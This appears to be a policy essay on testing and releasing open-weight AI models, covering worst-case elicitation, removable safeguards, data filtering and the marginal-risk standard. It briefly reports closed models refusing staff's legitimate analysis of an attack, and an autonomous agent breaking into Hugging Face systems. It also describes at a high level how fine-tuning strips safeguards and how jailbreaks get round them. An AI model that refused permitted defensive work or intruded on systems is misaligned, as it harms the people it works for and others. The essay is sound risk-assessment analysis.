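The tiers for money and time draw on records of real attacks. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, for example, nearly all cost less than $50,000. There is little data on expensive attacks, and Zhang treats the highest tier for money as provisional.

Zhang gives two examples. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory but less than $1,000. This person already knows the textbook material, so a quiz on biology facts would be a poor measure of how much a model could help them. Testers should instead measure how well the model helps participants with doctorates to plan. The second example is a group of five criminals with rented computers, at least $50,000 and about a week.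 They are good with AI but know little about their target, so testers should measure how much the model speeds up research on a target and how far it lowers the skill needed for an attack. A model that recites facts well but plans badly could be valuable to the criminals and nearly useless to the microbiologist.

An attacker with more money and patience can make more attempts, which can also change the verdict on a single task. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success is about 10% with five attempts and 87% with 100. Repeated attempts matter most in hacking, where an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked. In a laboratory, each failure uses time and materials, and the reason for it may be unclear.

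Zhang recommends that developers write down the attacker profile before testing, as medical researchers register a trial's plan before seeing its results. This would stop a developer from deciding after a bad result that the attacker was unrealistic. It would also let outsiders see when two companies that seem to disagree about a model have tested it against different attackers.

A profile of a single attacker can understate the danger of open weights, because attackers can use each other's work. The microbiologist could not pay for much training, but someone richer could retrain the model and post the result for the microbiologist to download for free. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss. Few terrorists have had that much money, but the assumption is more reasonable if it describes the best-funded person who might share a modified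 copy. Testers should therefore consider everyone likely to work on the model when they estimate technical sophistication and money spent on training. Knowledge, equipment and time are harder to share, so the individual attacker's limits on these still matter.

### A margin for techniques not yet invented

Even a well-funded test can use only the techniques that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for later techniques with a safety buffer, so that a developer acts at a lower level of capability than the one it considers dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

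Davidson and colleagues add that a developer can use a smaller buffer if it monitors the model's use and steps in when users find dangerous improvements. The developer of an open-weight model cannot step in, so its buffer has to cover any improvements people may discover later.

Nobody knows how large that buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques but lacked the data to say how quickly the returns fall. A developer could roughly estimate the buffer by retesting its older models with current techniques and comparing the results with those from their release. If a two-year-old model now solves twice as many tasks as it did at release, a 10% buffer is too small.

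The buffer only has to last until a clearly more capable model is freely available, which could be a matter of months, even though copies of the weights may last indefinitely. Techniques invented in ten years will probably work better on the models of that time, so an attacker would have little reason to use the old model.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Worst-case testing would be less necessary if developers could build safeguards that downloaders could not remove. Researchers have tried training finished models to resist later changes or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The inventors of these methods often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best have so far failed after several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The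 few methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, has worked better. O'Brien and others at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained a model without much of the hazardous biology. By Casper's account, it resisted attempts to restore that knowledge about ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

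The effect of filtering seems to depend heavily on how much data is removed and what it covers. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. A model can still learn plenty from the remaining half, so this does not contradict the other result. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for removing a whole field, and less well for a niche topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. It may not work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

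Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered model from O'Brien's group could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has properly tested whether filtering a field out of a model's training data makes the model worse at searching for and reading material on that field. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so a filtered model may well do worse.

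Testers can assume that a model's ordinary refusals have been removed. If the developer filtered knowledge out of the training data, however, testers need to measure how much money, skill and material it takes to put that knowledge back, and how well the model performs when given relevant documents. They should also try several kinds of modification, because a safeguard that holds against one can fail against another. If everyone used the same attack, developers could build superficial safeguards that defeated only that attack.

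Even making a safeguard ten times as durable may add little to an attacker's costs. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material may be harder, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. A durable safeguard therefore justifies a lower risk estimate only if testers have shown that restoring the removed knowledge is difficult for the attackers they are worried about, including anyone who might share the result.

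### False alarms, costs and proof of safety

A test that assumes a rich and skilled attacker can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Most tests also use stand-ins for the real harm, such as hacking exercises or questions about laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues say that a low score on their hacking exercises is a strong sign that a model lacks necessary skills, but caution that a high score does not guarantee it has reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability. A developer can therefore use worst-case elicitation to clear models that still score badly, and follow up a high score with a more realistic test, such as a human uplift trial.

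Krueger's remark that tests can show danger but not safety holds for tests of the dangerous act itself. A stand-in task gives weaker evidence either way, because success at it does not prove that the model is dangerous, and failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard and the real task needs the same skills.

Krueger also told the Canadian parliamentary committee not to expect any amount of investment to solve the problem in the foreseeable future. Anthropic's experience in the same month supports this. After extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that clear answers might soon be "difficult or impossible" to get. Anthropic could keep monitoring how people used that model, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to decide whether to publish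 despite this uncertainty. If it demanded proof of safety, it could never publish a capable model, so in practice it has to decide what probability of danger is acceptable.

Cost is a more practical objection. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Biology tests need specialists as well as computing power. Worst-case testing also creates a more dangerous model than the one the developer plans to release, and the developer has to keep it from leaking. All of this is harder for a small company or a university than for OpenAI.

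The $36 experiment suggests that a useful first check can be cheap, at least for hacking. A small developer could start with such a check and pay for more testing only if the model comes near a threshold. Shared testing software would also help. Casper and colleagues describe two such toolkits, although neither covers the full range of modifications. A small developer whose model turns out to be very capable would still bear the burden of further testing, but that model could do as much harm as the same model from a large company.

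### When to stop testing

Testers can always try another technique, so worst-case elicitation has no natural end. Wei and colleagues propose that testers keep allowing more attempts and steps until the score stops rising, then publish evidence that it has. In their experiments, each increase helped less than the one before, so the rule is workable for a given method. But a score can level off because that method has reached its limit, even though a different method would raise it again.

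Option value supplies another rule, which is to keep testing while the next round is worth more than it costs, including the cost of delay. The worth of a round depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much that change would save. In the earlier testing example, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and missing the danger meant a net loss of 400 with open weights or 90 with a closed service. Suppose each round costs 2, never raises a false alarm, and has a 50% chance of finding a danger that earlier rounds missed. Every round that finds nothing makes danger less likely:

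| Rounds that found nothing | Chance the model is dangerous | Worth of the next round, open weights | Worth of the next round, closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

If no round finds anything, the developer should stop testing after four rounds if it plans to publish the weights, and after two if it plans to launch a closed service. The chance of danger never reaches zero, but eventually another round would reduce it too little to be worth running.

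This rule can conflict with the advice to test until the score levels off. If a model has clearly crossed the threshold for withholding it, the developer can stop testing even though the score is still rising, because a higher score would not change the decision. If the score has levelled off just below the threshold, the developer should try another method or bring in a different team.

The weak point is the invented 50% chance of finding a missed danger. A second round of testing by the same people with the same methods will probably miss what the first one missed, so it is less useful than the table suggests. A developer could estimate the true figure by giving testers models with a hidden ability that the developer knows about and counting how often the testers elicit it.

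The table also counts losses to everyone, but the developer pays for the tests. If the developer bore only a tenth of the net loss from an open release, the first round of tests would be worth exactly what it cost the developer, who would have no financial reason to run a second.

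## Marginal risk as a test for release

Worst-case elicitation shows how much harm attackers could do with a model, but not how much of it they could already do by other means. If a nearly identical model is already on Hugging Face, withholding the new one may prevent little harm. Supporters of the marginal-risk standard therefore want developers and regulators to judge a release by how much risk it adds.

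### A difference between two worlds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the additional risk that society faces because of them. The comparison can be with closed models, with older technology such as web search, or with some other reference point. As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

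Both terms cover the same future period. Without the release, criminals would keep the tools they have and other companies would go on publishing models. This comparison scenario is called the baseline, and choosing a different one can completely change the answer.

"Marginal" here means additional, as in economics, not small. A model that let any novice make a pathogen would have an enormous marginal risk. Marginal risk can also be tiny while the total risk is high. For example, if attackers already have ten models that do what they need, an eleventh may add almost nothing. Marginal risk can even be negative, if defenders use the new model to fix more flaws than attackers exploit.

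Marginal risk is often easier to estimate than absolute risk. To estimate the absolute risk of biological attacks, an analyst has to forecast how many people will try, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do, and there is little data on any of these. A human uplift trial avoids much of this work by comparing people who use the model with a control group that doesn't. Anything else that makes the task easy or hard affects both groups, so the researchers don't have to account for it.

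The shortcut has a limit, which shows up when the total is written out:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 20 groups attempt a biological attack in a decade and each has a 1% chance of success, so that 0.2 attacks succeed on average. If a new model leaves the 1% unchanged and prompts no new attempts, its marginal risk is zero. This holds for 2,000 groups too, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many there are. But if the model doubles the chance of success, it adds an average of 0.2 successful attacks when there are 20 groups and 20 when there are 2,000. It is therefore easier to establish that a release adds no risk than to estimate how much it adds.

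### The six steps

To assess marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. The paper's 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, including some that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

One of their two worked examples is the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It goes through the six steps as follows:

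1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, the way people would carry it out, and the people and resources involved. Here the culprits are individuals, or groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of public figures or of people they know.
2. **Existing risk.** The analyst asks how much of this happens without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot that used older, cruder software had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
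3. **Existing defences.** The analyst looks at what already limits the harm. The software runs on ordinary computers and has spread too widely to suppress, but social media platforms can remove the images. A nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates these removals across platforms.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst compares open models with the alternatives. A user can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone has shared that version, people without any skill in Photoshop can use it. Developers of closed image models can enforce limits on such requests, while users of open ones get round them easily. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents.
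5. **Ease of defence.** The analyst considers how society could respond to the added risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so keeping them out of circulation isn't feasible. Platforms can still act against versions tailored to make such images, and against the images themselves. Several legislatures were considering penalties, though anonymous and encrypted channels make enforcement doubtful.
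6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion depends on. Better safeguards in future models would not affect the models already in circulation, and misuse could move to small or hidden sites if the large platforms acted.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk here and that good defences are hard to find. The method can therefore produce evidence against a release as well as for one.

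Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their other example, the automated search for software flaws, and rated its marginal risk as low. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks. Defenders could use the same models and have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably stop malicious use, because an honest engineer and a criminal may send the same request.

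This rating depended on a stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have since improved a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, a weekly newsletter, reported in November that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could compromise the Firefox browser. Defenders have stronger tools too, so the marginal risk may still be low, but nobody can infer that from an assessment made in early 2024.

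### What the early studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, against the six steps. Only one, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered all six. Its authors found that realistic images of this kind made up under 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They also traced most of the computer-generated material to the open Stable Diffusion models and reviewed the possible defences and their weaknesses.

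The other six had gaps. A study of biological weapons clearly described the threat, which was an untrained person obtaining and creating a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. But it did not compare the model's help with what that person could find on the internet, or examine what a jailbroken closed model would provide. A study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger than the cost of writing it.

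A study with such a gap can still be correct, but Kapoor and colleagues say these studies are not enough on their own to show that open models increase the risk to society. They also cite two 2024 studies in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

The March 2026 trial, in which leading models made novices far more accurate on biosecurity tasks, suggests that newer models do add risk. But it compared AI with web search, not open models with closed ones, so it can't show how much of the added risk comes from publishing weights.

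Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their six steps as a complete method for deciding on a release. The steps include no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, or to count what society loses if a developer withholds a model. They cover only known kinds of misuse and leave out unforeseen dangers. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative.

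### The argument for the standard

The case for judging releases by marginal risk has three premises and a conclusion:

- Only the effects of a decision should count for or against it.
- Other models and tools already provide much of the capability in question.
- Restricting releases has costs.
- A restriction therefore needs evidence that the release would add risk.

The premise about effects is attractive because harm that will happen anyway is no reason to choose one option over another. The earlier calculations of option value, where publishing a dangerous model caused a loss of 500, also relied on it. If people would have done four-fifths of that harm with some other model, the release adds a loss of only 100. With the other figures unchanged, waiting to learn more is then never better than publishing at once.

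The effects of a release go beyond what people do with the model. A release may push competitors to publish sooner or give other developers a better starting point for their own models. An analyst who counts only direct misuse will misjudge the marginal risk.

The marginal risk argument for release only works if similar capability is available elsewhere, and that varies by model. It doesn't support releasing a model well ahead of everything public. Even two models with the same test score may differ in how much they cost to run or how easily people can retrain them. A closed model is also not a full substitute for an open one, because the developer may close an attacker's account. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe.

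Kapoor and colleagues point out that open-weight developers cannot comply with some rules at all. If a law made developers responsible for everything people later did with their models, open-weight developers could not comply, because they cannot see or stop those uses. This is a good reason to be careful with bans and liability rules, but a much weaker objection to testing, which usually burdens society far less and so needs less evidence to justify it.

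Even if all three premises are true, they only support weighing the added risk of a release against the downsides of restricting it. To conclude that any restriction first requires evidence, one must also assume that the developer may publish when nobody knows the added risk.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Kapoor and colleagues put most of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They think policymakers can consider further measures once researchers have reduced the uncertainty about a particular misuse and shown that the marginal risk is large enough to matter. The software platform GitHub told NTIA in 2024 that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

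Krueger, the Mila professor, takes the opposite view. *inkhaven a menu*, a list of blog posts Krueger planned to write in 2026, includes one rejecting the idea that people who warn of human extinction from AI must provide clear-cut evidence.

Much of this disagreement is about what "no evidence" means. It may mean that competent people looked hard and found nothing, which lowers the chance of danger, as each clean round of testing did in the earlier example. Or it may mean that nobody has looked properly, which leaves the chance unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, so anyone who cites their finding as proof of low risk has misread it.

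NTIA noted that researchers do most of their work on models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might appear only after its release. A government that waited for that evidence would then be too late to stop the release.

The developer can avoid this problem because it has the model before anyone else does. It is reasonable to expect the developer to produce the evidence about its own model, since outsiders can't do so without its help. But a government that wants to restrict a whole class of models should itself have to justify the restriction, because it would burden harmless models along with dangerous ones.

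However, neither side needs to prove its case. With the figures used earlier for the value of waiting, a developer should publish at once if the chance of danger is 1% and wait if it is 10%. A rule that put the whole burden of proof on one side would give the wrong answer in one of these cases.

### From consensus to caution

NTIA's 2024 report made marginal risk the basis of US policy analysis on open weights. The agency counted a risk only if it exceeded the risk from each of three alternatives: closed models, other technology and less capable AI models, and models whose weights were already public.

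Under these conditions, a danger that open and closed models pose equally does not count as marginal, however large it is. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that both kinds of risk need managing. The agency was using marginal risk to decide whether open weights deserved special restrictions, not whether a given model is safe enough to publish, so a model can pass NTIA's comparison and still be too dangerous to release.

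Most who commented on the approach supported it. Supporters included Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, which have a stake in the outcome, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on threats such as pandemics. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported in the first *International AI Safety Report* that "high-level consensus" had emerged in favour of assessing openness by marginal risk. Under their definition, a release could decrease a risk as well as increase it.

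In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues are more reserved. They call marginal risk "one approach" and say that estimating how a release will affect later harm is complex and depends on context. They also warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk. They want developers of open-weight models to run tests beyond those used for closed models.

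Tse, Galeev and colleagues also draw on both standards in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026). The framework is from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3. They commit to weighing openness against its marginal risks at every stage. They also argue that test results should trigger action at a lower level of capability for open-weight models, which creates a larger safety buffer.

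The burden of proof also matters in the framework of Tse and colleagues, who leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. This applies the marginal-risk standard consistently, but it means that a little-studied risk gets no weight in a decision that nobody can reverse.

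### The second unsafe laboratory

Krueger objects to the standard itself. A post on the 2026 list is titled "Marginal risk is BS", and its description calls judging AI development and deployment by marginal risk "a ridiculous idea". Krueger's main argument is an analogy with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. In the analogy, one such laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and the people running it learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable, because "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but hardly ever for putting everybody's life at risk.

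He adds that the standard discourages cooperation. AI companies should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks. If each company instead takes the others' recklessness as given, all of them can keep building such systems.

The laboratory analogy is a good argument against excusing a risk because others already take it, but a weaker one against calculating marginal risk by subtraction. Suppose one careless laboratory creates a 1% monthly chance of a pandemic. Adding a second, equally careless laboratory whose accidents are independent raises the chance to 1.99%. The second laboratory's marginal risk is therefore 0.99 percentage points, nearly as much as if it were the only one, so anyone applying the marginal-risk standard correctly would shut it down.

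Whether a new open-weight model adds risk as a second laboratory does depends on the kind of harm. The risk of accidents grows with each laboratory, and the same may hold for the risk of AI systems escaping human control. The risk of misuse often doesn't grow this way. A criminal who already has a model good enough for a fraud won't commit a second fraud just because another company publishes an equally good one. The new model adds risk if it is cheaper, easier to use or better at the task, or if it reaches people who had nothing suitable before.

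Part of the moral objection to releasing a model remains even when the marginal risk is zero. A member of a firing squad changes nothing by shooting, since the other bullets would kill the prisoner anyway, but many people would still hold that person partly responsible. Those who agree reject the premise that only the effects of a decision count. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about this premise, and better measurements of AI models will not settle the question.

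### Three developers

Krueger also argued from the number of leading AI developers. There are somewhere between three and ten, so a simple estimate puts one developer's marginal risk at a tenth to a third of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

A reader replied with a counter-example. Suppose each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome, and has only a 10% chance of having made the AI safe. The chance of disaster is then the chance that at least one developer succeeds, multiplied by 0.9. For three developers this is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.28%. The reader also worked out the figure for two, and the same formula gives the figure for one:

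| Number of developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted the correction and agreed to edit the post, noting that the simple estimate is more accurate when the risk is smaller. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such an AI instead of 80%, the total for three would be about 2.7%, and the third developer would add almost exactly a third of that. Krueger also pointed out that developers use similar technology, so their failures are likely to be correlated, which is another reason an extra developer may add less than its share of the risk.

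The counter-example corrects Krueger's arithmetic but supports the wider complaint, and the reader agreed that such calculations ignore the possibility of coordination. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. Those three reductions add up to 8.64 points, but if all three developers stopped, the whole 89.28% risk would disappear. Marginal risk measures what one company can change by itself, so a government that can set rules for every company should use the risk from all of them together.

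### At least as safe as what exists

The marginal-risk standard looks much like GAMAB, a rail safety rule that originated in France. GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good") and requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. The European railway standard EN 50126 gives it as one example of how to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

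Under GAMAB, engineers compare the risk of a new system with the risk of an old one, whereas a marginal risk test measures how much the new system adds to the total. A new rail line that attracts extra passengers can lead to some extra deaths and still pass GAMAB, because each journey is as safe as before. Conversely, a line more dangerous than its predecessors fails even if it barely changes the national accident figures.

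GAMAB also depends on the quality of the system used for comparison. Existing railways are a sensible reference because authorities have approved them and passengers have used them for years. The rule would not justify Krueger's second laboratory, because nobody has accepted the risk of the first. Open-weight models present the same problem. A model may be public only because its developer chose to publish it, which does not show that anyone judged its risk acceptable.

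## Choosing the baseline for marginal risk

GAMAB works for railways because engineers can agree on which existing lines to compare a new one with. AI developers have no agreed baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they compare new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models.

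### One model, five baselines

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and first runs a human uplift trial. Of every 100 novices who use the model, 55 complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Under the developer's own rule, a release may add at most 5 successes per 100. The figures for the comparison groups are invented:

| Baseline | Successes per 100 novices | Added by the new model | Result |
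|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only a web search | 10 | 45 | Fails |
| Best models of 2023 | 15 | 40 | Fails |
| The developer's previous model | 47 | 8 | Fails |
| Best closed model, safeguards on | 20 | 35 | Fails |
| Best open-weight model already published | 52 | 3 | Passes |

The model fails against four baselines and passes against the fifth, and every figure in the table could be accurate.

Comparison with a no-AI baseline shows how much risk AI has added in total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to construct this baseline. Analysts use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert feedback to estimate each step of a scenario as if language models did not exist, then estimate what the models change. This method doesn't work for the risk of AI escaping human control, which has no equivalent in a world without AI. The comparison is also becoming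 artificial for misuse, since ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers.

A baseline fixed at a past date, such as 2023, makes results from different years comparable. The developer's previous model is the most convenient baseline, because the developer has both models and can test them in the same way. But it can be very misleading if the previous model was closed. A company that had only run a closed service, and then published the weights of a slightly better model, would report a small increase in risk even though the release made all of the model's capabilities openly available for the first time.

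The strongest open-weight model already published is the best single baseline for judging what one release changes, because it comes closest to what an attacker can get without anyone's permission. However, this baseline rises each time a stronger open-weight model is released. Developers can also report several comparisons, and Zhang notes that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models.

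### Closed models behind safeguards

Suppose the closed model in the table would help 70 novices in 100 if its safeguards were off. A developer that used this figure as the baseline would report that its own model helps 15 fewer, and the model would pass easily, even though novices can't use the closed model without its safeguards.

Published comparisons often measure closed models with some of their safeguards off. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with US closed models. They disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The public versions of those models have these safeguards on.

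In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The best US models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11. Kimi K3 was a clear advance over the models anyone could already download, but it offered attackers nothing new compared with the US models without safeguards.

A closed model with its safeguards on isn't a perfect baseline either, because some people get round them. If one novice in five found a lasting jailbreak, the closed model would help 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 in 100, and the new open-weight model would add 25. To find the real share of novices who would succeed in this, testers have to attack the safeguards and estimate how soon the developer would notice and close the account.

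Safeguards on closed models do block work, sometimes by people they aren't meant to stop. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case in which an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The incident doesn't show how often closed models refuse attackers, but it shows that people with access to a closed model can't always use its full capability.

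Tse and colleagues nevertheless match the amount of testing to a model's distance from the best closed models. A release that beats them gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one at the same level gets standard tests, and one well below gets simplified tests. A model like Kimi K3 could therefore qualify for simplified hacking tests while being the most capable hacking model anyone can download. Distance from the best published open-weight model would be a better guide.

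### Fixed and moving baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as developers release more dangerous ones. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which kind they meant. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

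A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose each release may raise total risk by up to 5% over its level just before that release, and ten releases in a row each add 4%. If R₀ is the risk at the start, the risk after n releases is:

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.04ⁿ

If ten successive releases each raise risk by 4% over the one before, all ten pass a 5% limit, but the total risk ends up about 48% higher, because 1.04¹⁰ is about 1.48. If the 5% limit applied to the increase since the start, the second release would fail, because risk would have risen by 8.16%.

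Total risk could rise by less than 48%, because defences may improve and two models that help the same criminals in the same way may together add less risk than the sum of their separate effects. If better defences cut total risk by 4% between releases, the total would stay almost flat. A developer that looks only at the 4% its own model adds cannot tell whether total risk is building up or staying flat.

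*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A percentage limit also allows larger increases as the total risk grows. If the risk starts at 100 units and the limit is 5%, the first release may add 5 units. If ten releases each add the maximum, the next may add about 8.1.

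The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls this gradual accumulation "risk creep". Its June 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* compares fixed historical standards with moving ones and warns that under a moving standard, an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone.

The Forum also gives reasons for using a moving baseline. A developer that holds itself to the standards of 2023 may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to maintain those standards unless the whole industry has to meet them. Dangers also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline fixed at one date doesn't account for those changes.

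The disadvantage a cautious company faces against its competitors is a real practical problem, but it is no reason to think the risk is lower. Analysts can partly address the point about other changes in the world by updating a pre-AI baseline for better defences and newly public dangerous information, while still leaving out other AI models.

A better argument for moving baselines is that a release should be judged only by its own effects. In the opening example, even an exact copy of the best published open-weight model would fail against a 2023 baseline because it adds 37 successes, although withholding it would protect nobody. A fixed baseline is therefore a poor way to decide on a single release, though it is good for tracking the total increase in risk.

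### Relying on a competitor's model

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines a baseline that moves with competitors' releases. It accepts marginal risk as generally sensible but criticises companies that reserve the right to weaken their own protections if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

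A company that uses a competitor's model as its baseline has to establish that the model has the dangerous capability. It may overestimate that model's capability if it relies on press releases or on tests unlike its own. Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

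The company must also show that the competitor's protections are weaker. It may underestimate them, because competitors keep some protections secret and some aren't visible in a model's behaviour. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods.

Even if the company gets both of these right, it has to show that weakening its own protections would not meaningfully increase total risk. To do that, it must decide how large an increase is meaningful and which protections it can do without. Williams and colleagues point out that companies' frameworks don't explain how they would do any of this. The company also has a commercial reason to make these mistakes, since protections take time and money.

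A competitor's model is easier to assess as a baseline if its weights are open, because a company can download it, test it thoroughly and assume that attackers will remove its refusals. The company still has to work out what attackers would do if they had both its own model and the competitor's.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions under which total risk would stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable:

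- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the competitor's model can help them. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because an attacker may use a famous model without knowing that a more dangerous one exists.
- **Low switching costs.** Attackers can move to the competitor's model with little trouble. This is also questionable, because some models are much harder to run than others.
- **No complementarities.** Attackers gain nothing by using the two models together. This is unlikely, since models have different strengths.

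The hardware needed to run an open-weight model greatly affects its marginal risk. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors. A new model that matched Kimi K3's test scores but ran on a laptop would add risk because far more people could use it.

The conditions are even less likely to hold for other kinds of harm. The harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever other models exist. For loss of control, a second dangerous model may add nearly as much risk as the first, like Krueger's second laboratory.

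Williams and colleagues think that even perfect assessments of marginal risk could erode standards. If every company measures itself against its competitors, the least responsible one sets the standard for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They find similar reasoning in virus research, where one more laboratory studying a virus that others already study may count as a small added risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

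They also give a legal analogy in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. A developer could therefore face legal claims even if its marginal contribution to a harm was zero.

The brief mainly discusses safeguards that a company could strengthen again if it found it had misjudged a competitor. A developer that publishes weights because a competitor's model looked equally dangerous cannot correct its mistake this way.

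### Unequal elicitation

A comparison can also go wrong when testers bring out more of one model's ability than the other's. Suppose a new model has a true capability of 70 on some scale, but the testers measure 50. An existing model has a true capability of 60, and the testers measure 55. They report that the new model is 5 points less capable when it is 10 points more capable.

The size of the error depends on the two models' elicitation gaps:

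reported difference = true difference − (new model's gap − existing model's gap)

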